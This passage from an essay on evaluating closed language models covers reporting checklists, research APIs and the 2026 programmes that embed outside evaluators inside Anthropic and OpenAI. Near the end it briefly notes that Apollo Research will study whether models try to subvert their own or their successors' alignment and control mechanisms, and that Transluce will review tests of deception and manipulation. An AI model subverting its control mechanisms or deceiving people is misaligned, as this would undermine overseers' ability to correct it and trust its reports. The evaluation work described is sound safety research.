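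Psychologists have begun to discuss the same problem, since many now use language models as research tools. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their methods. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues propose a reporting standard, GUIDE-LLM, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*.

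GUIDE-LLM has 14 core items, including the model's version, the date of access, the exact prompts and any processing of the outputs. It permits closed models, and it makes it optional to explain the choice of model or to address the risk that test data leaked into the training data. Leaving out the leakage risk may be acceptable when a psychologist uses a model to sort survey answers and people check the results, but a benchmark study needs to address it.

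### What a study should report

None of the 14 core items covers response times. The list below combines these guidelines with the causes of error researchers have found when timing and scoring closed models.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| **For every test** | |
| Provider, endpoint, dated snapshot and service tier | One name can lead to several models, hosts and speeds |
| Date and time of each run | Readers can check for known faults and updates |
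| Chat product or API, and whether it kept any memory | Chat products add hidden prompts and may use earlier conversations |
| Full prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and scaffold | Each can change the score, the speed or both |
| Refusals, errors and switches to another model | The score can depend heavily on how the tester counts them, as it did for Fable 5 |
| **For accuracy** | |
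| Questions left out, number of runs and all their results | Readers can judge the role of chance and of selective reporting |
| How much effort went into the prompts for each model | A neglected baseline looks weaker than it is |
| Grading rules, and any checks by people | A strict format rule can fail correct answers |
| When the questions became public, and whether anyone had sent them to the provider | The model may have trained on them |
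| The model's raw answers | Others can grade them again after the provider retires the model |
| **For timing** | |
| When the clock started and stopped | Output speed can fall by more than a quarter if it includes the wait for the first token |
| Input, visible output and hidden reasoning tokens | Longer answers take longer on the same system |
| Tester's location, and number of requests in progress at once | Distance and parallel requests both affect the wait |
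| Whether prompts repeated the same opening text | The provider may have reused stored results |
| Median, mean, slowest replies and number of requests | A few slow replies can dominate the mean |
| For local models: chip, precision, software and batch size | Without them, nobody can repeat the local half of the comparison |

Reporting just two of these details, RoBERTa's batch size and the length of ChatGPT's replies, would have made Shah and Chava's 1,000-fold ratio much easier to interpret.

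Reporting all this takes little work for one model but can be a burden in a study of thirty. If space is short, the raw answers and a log of every request should come first, because readers can work out many of the other items from them. Even full reporting won't make a retired model available again or reveal the hardware it ran on.

### Research APIs

Companies can also give researchers more access than they sell to the public. Bucknall and Trager call this structured access and propose giving outsiders the minimum access their research requires. A research API could do this by offering fixed model versions, the probabilities of words the researcher chooses, and a way to switch off filters. These features would address many of the problems with versioning, credit assignment and restricted information without releasing any weights.

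If such an API also offered fine-tuning, researchers could test some claims about training data by fine-tuning copies of one snapshot on different data and comparing the results. This would show what the added data did, but not why the original model was good.

Researchers can already do much of this with open-weight models. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. For closed models, companies have mostly made separate arrangements with a few evaluators. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. The guide is a simple way to reduce disputes about scaffolds, and OpenAI could give it to everyone.

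### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people from METR | Internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | Their own assessments; Anthropic can't block them but can require redactions in narrow categories |
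| OpenAI, November 2026 | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | What each organisation's agreed scope covers | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all the relevant information public because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators see the information instead and publish their conclusions. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than the company's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

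Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). But bank examiners work for a regulator, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Another concern is that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

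Сизов reports that the redaction rules let Anthropic remove customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, which protects readers against misleading gaps. But a tester needs the architecture information to calculate idealized runtime, so METR could have everything required for that calculation and be unable to publish it.

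OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a narrower programme. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what it could not examine.

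NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

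Evaluators with enough access could check things that API customers can't, such as whether the training data contains benchmark questions, whether a published score came from the released model, and which chips the model ran on when its response time was measured. But the arrangements that give evaluators access exist to assess safety, and OpenAI's cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not benchmark scores or speed.

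Other researchers can't repeat these evaluations because they lack the same access to internal models and records. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Her company is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. A second organisation with the same access could repeat METR's tests at Anthropic, which would be the closest available substitute for public replication. Evaluators could also publish any of their tests that run on the public API, so that outsiders could repeat them on the released model.
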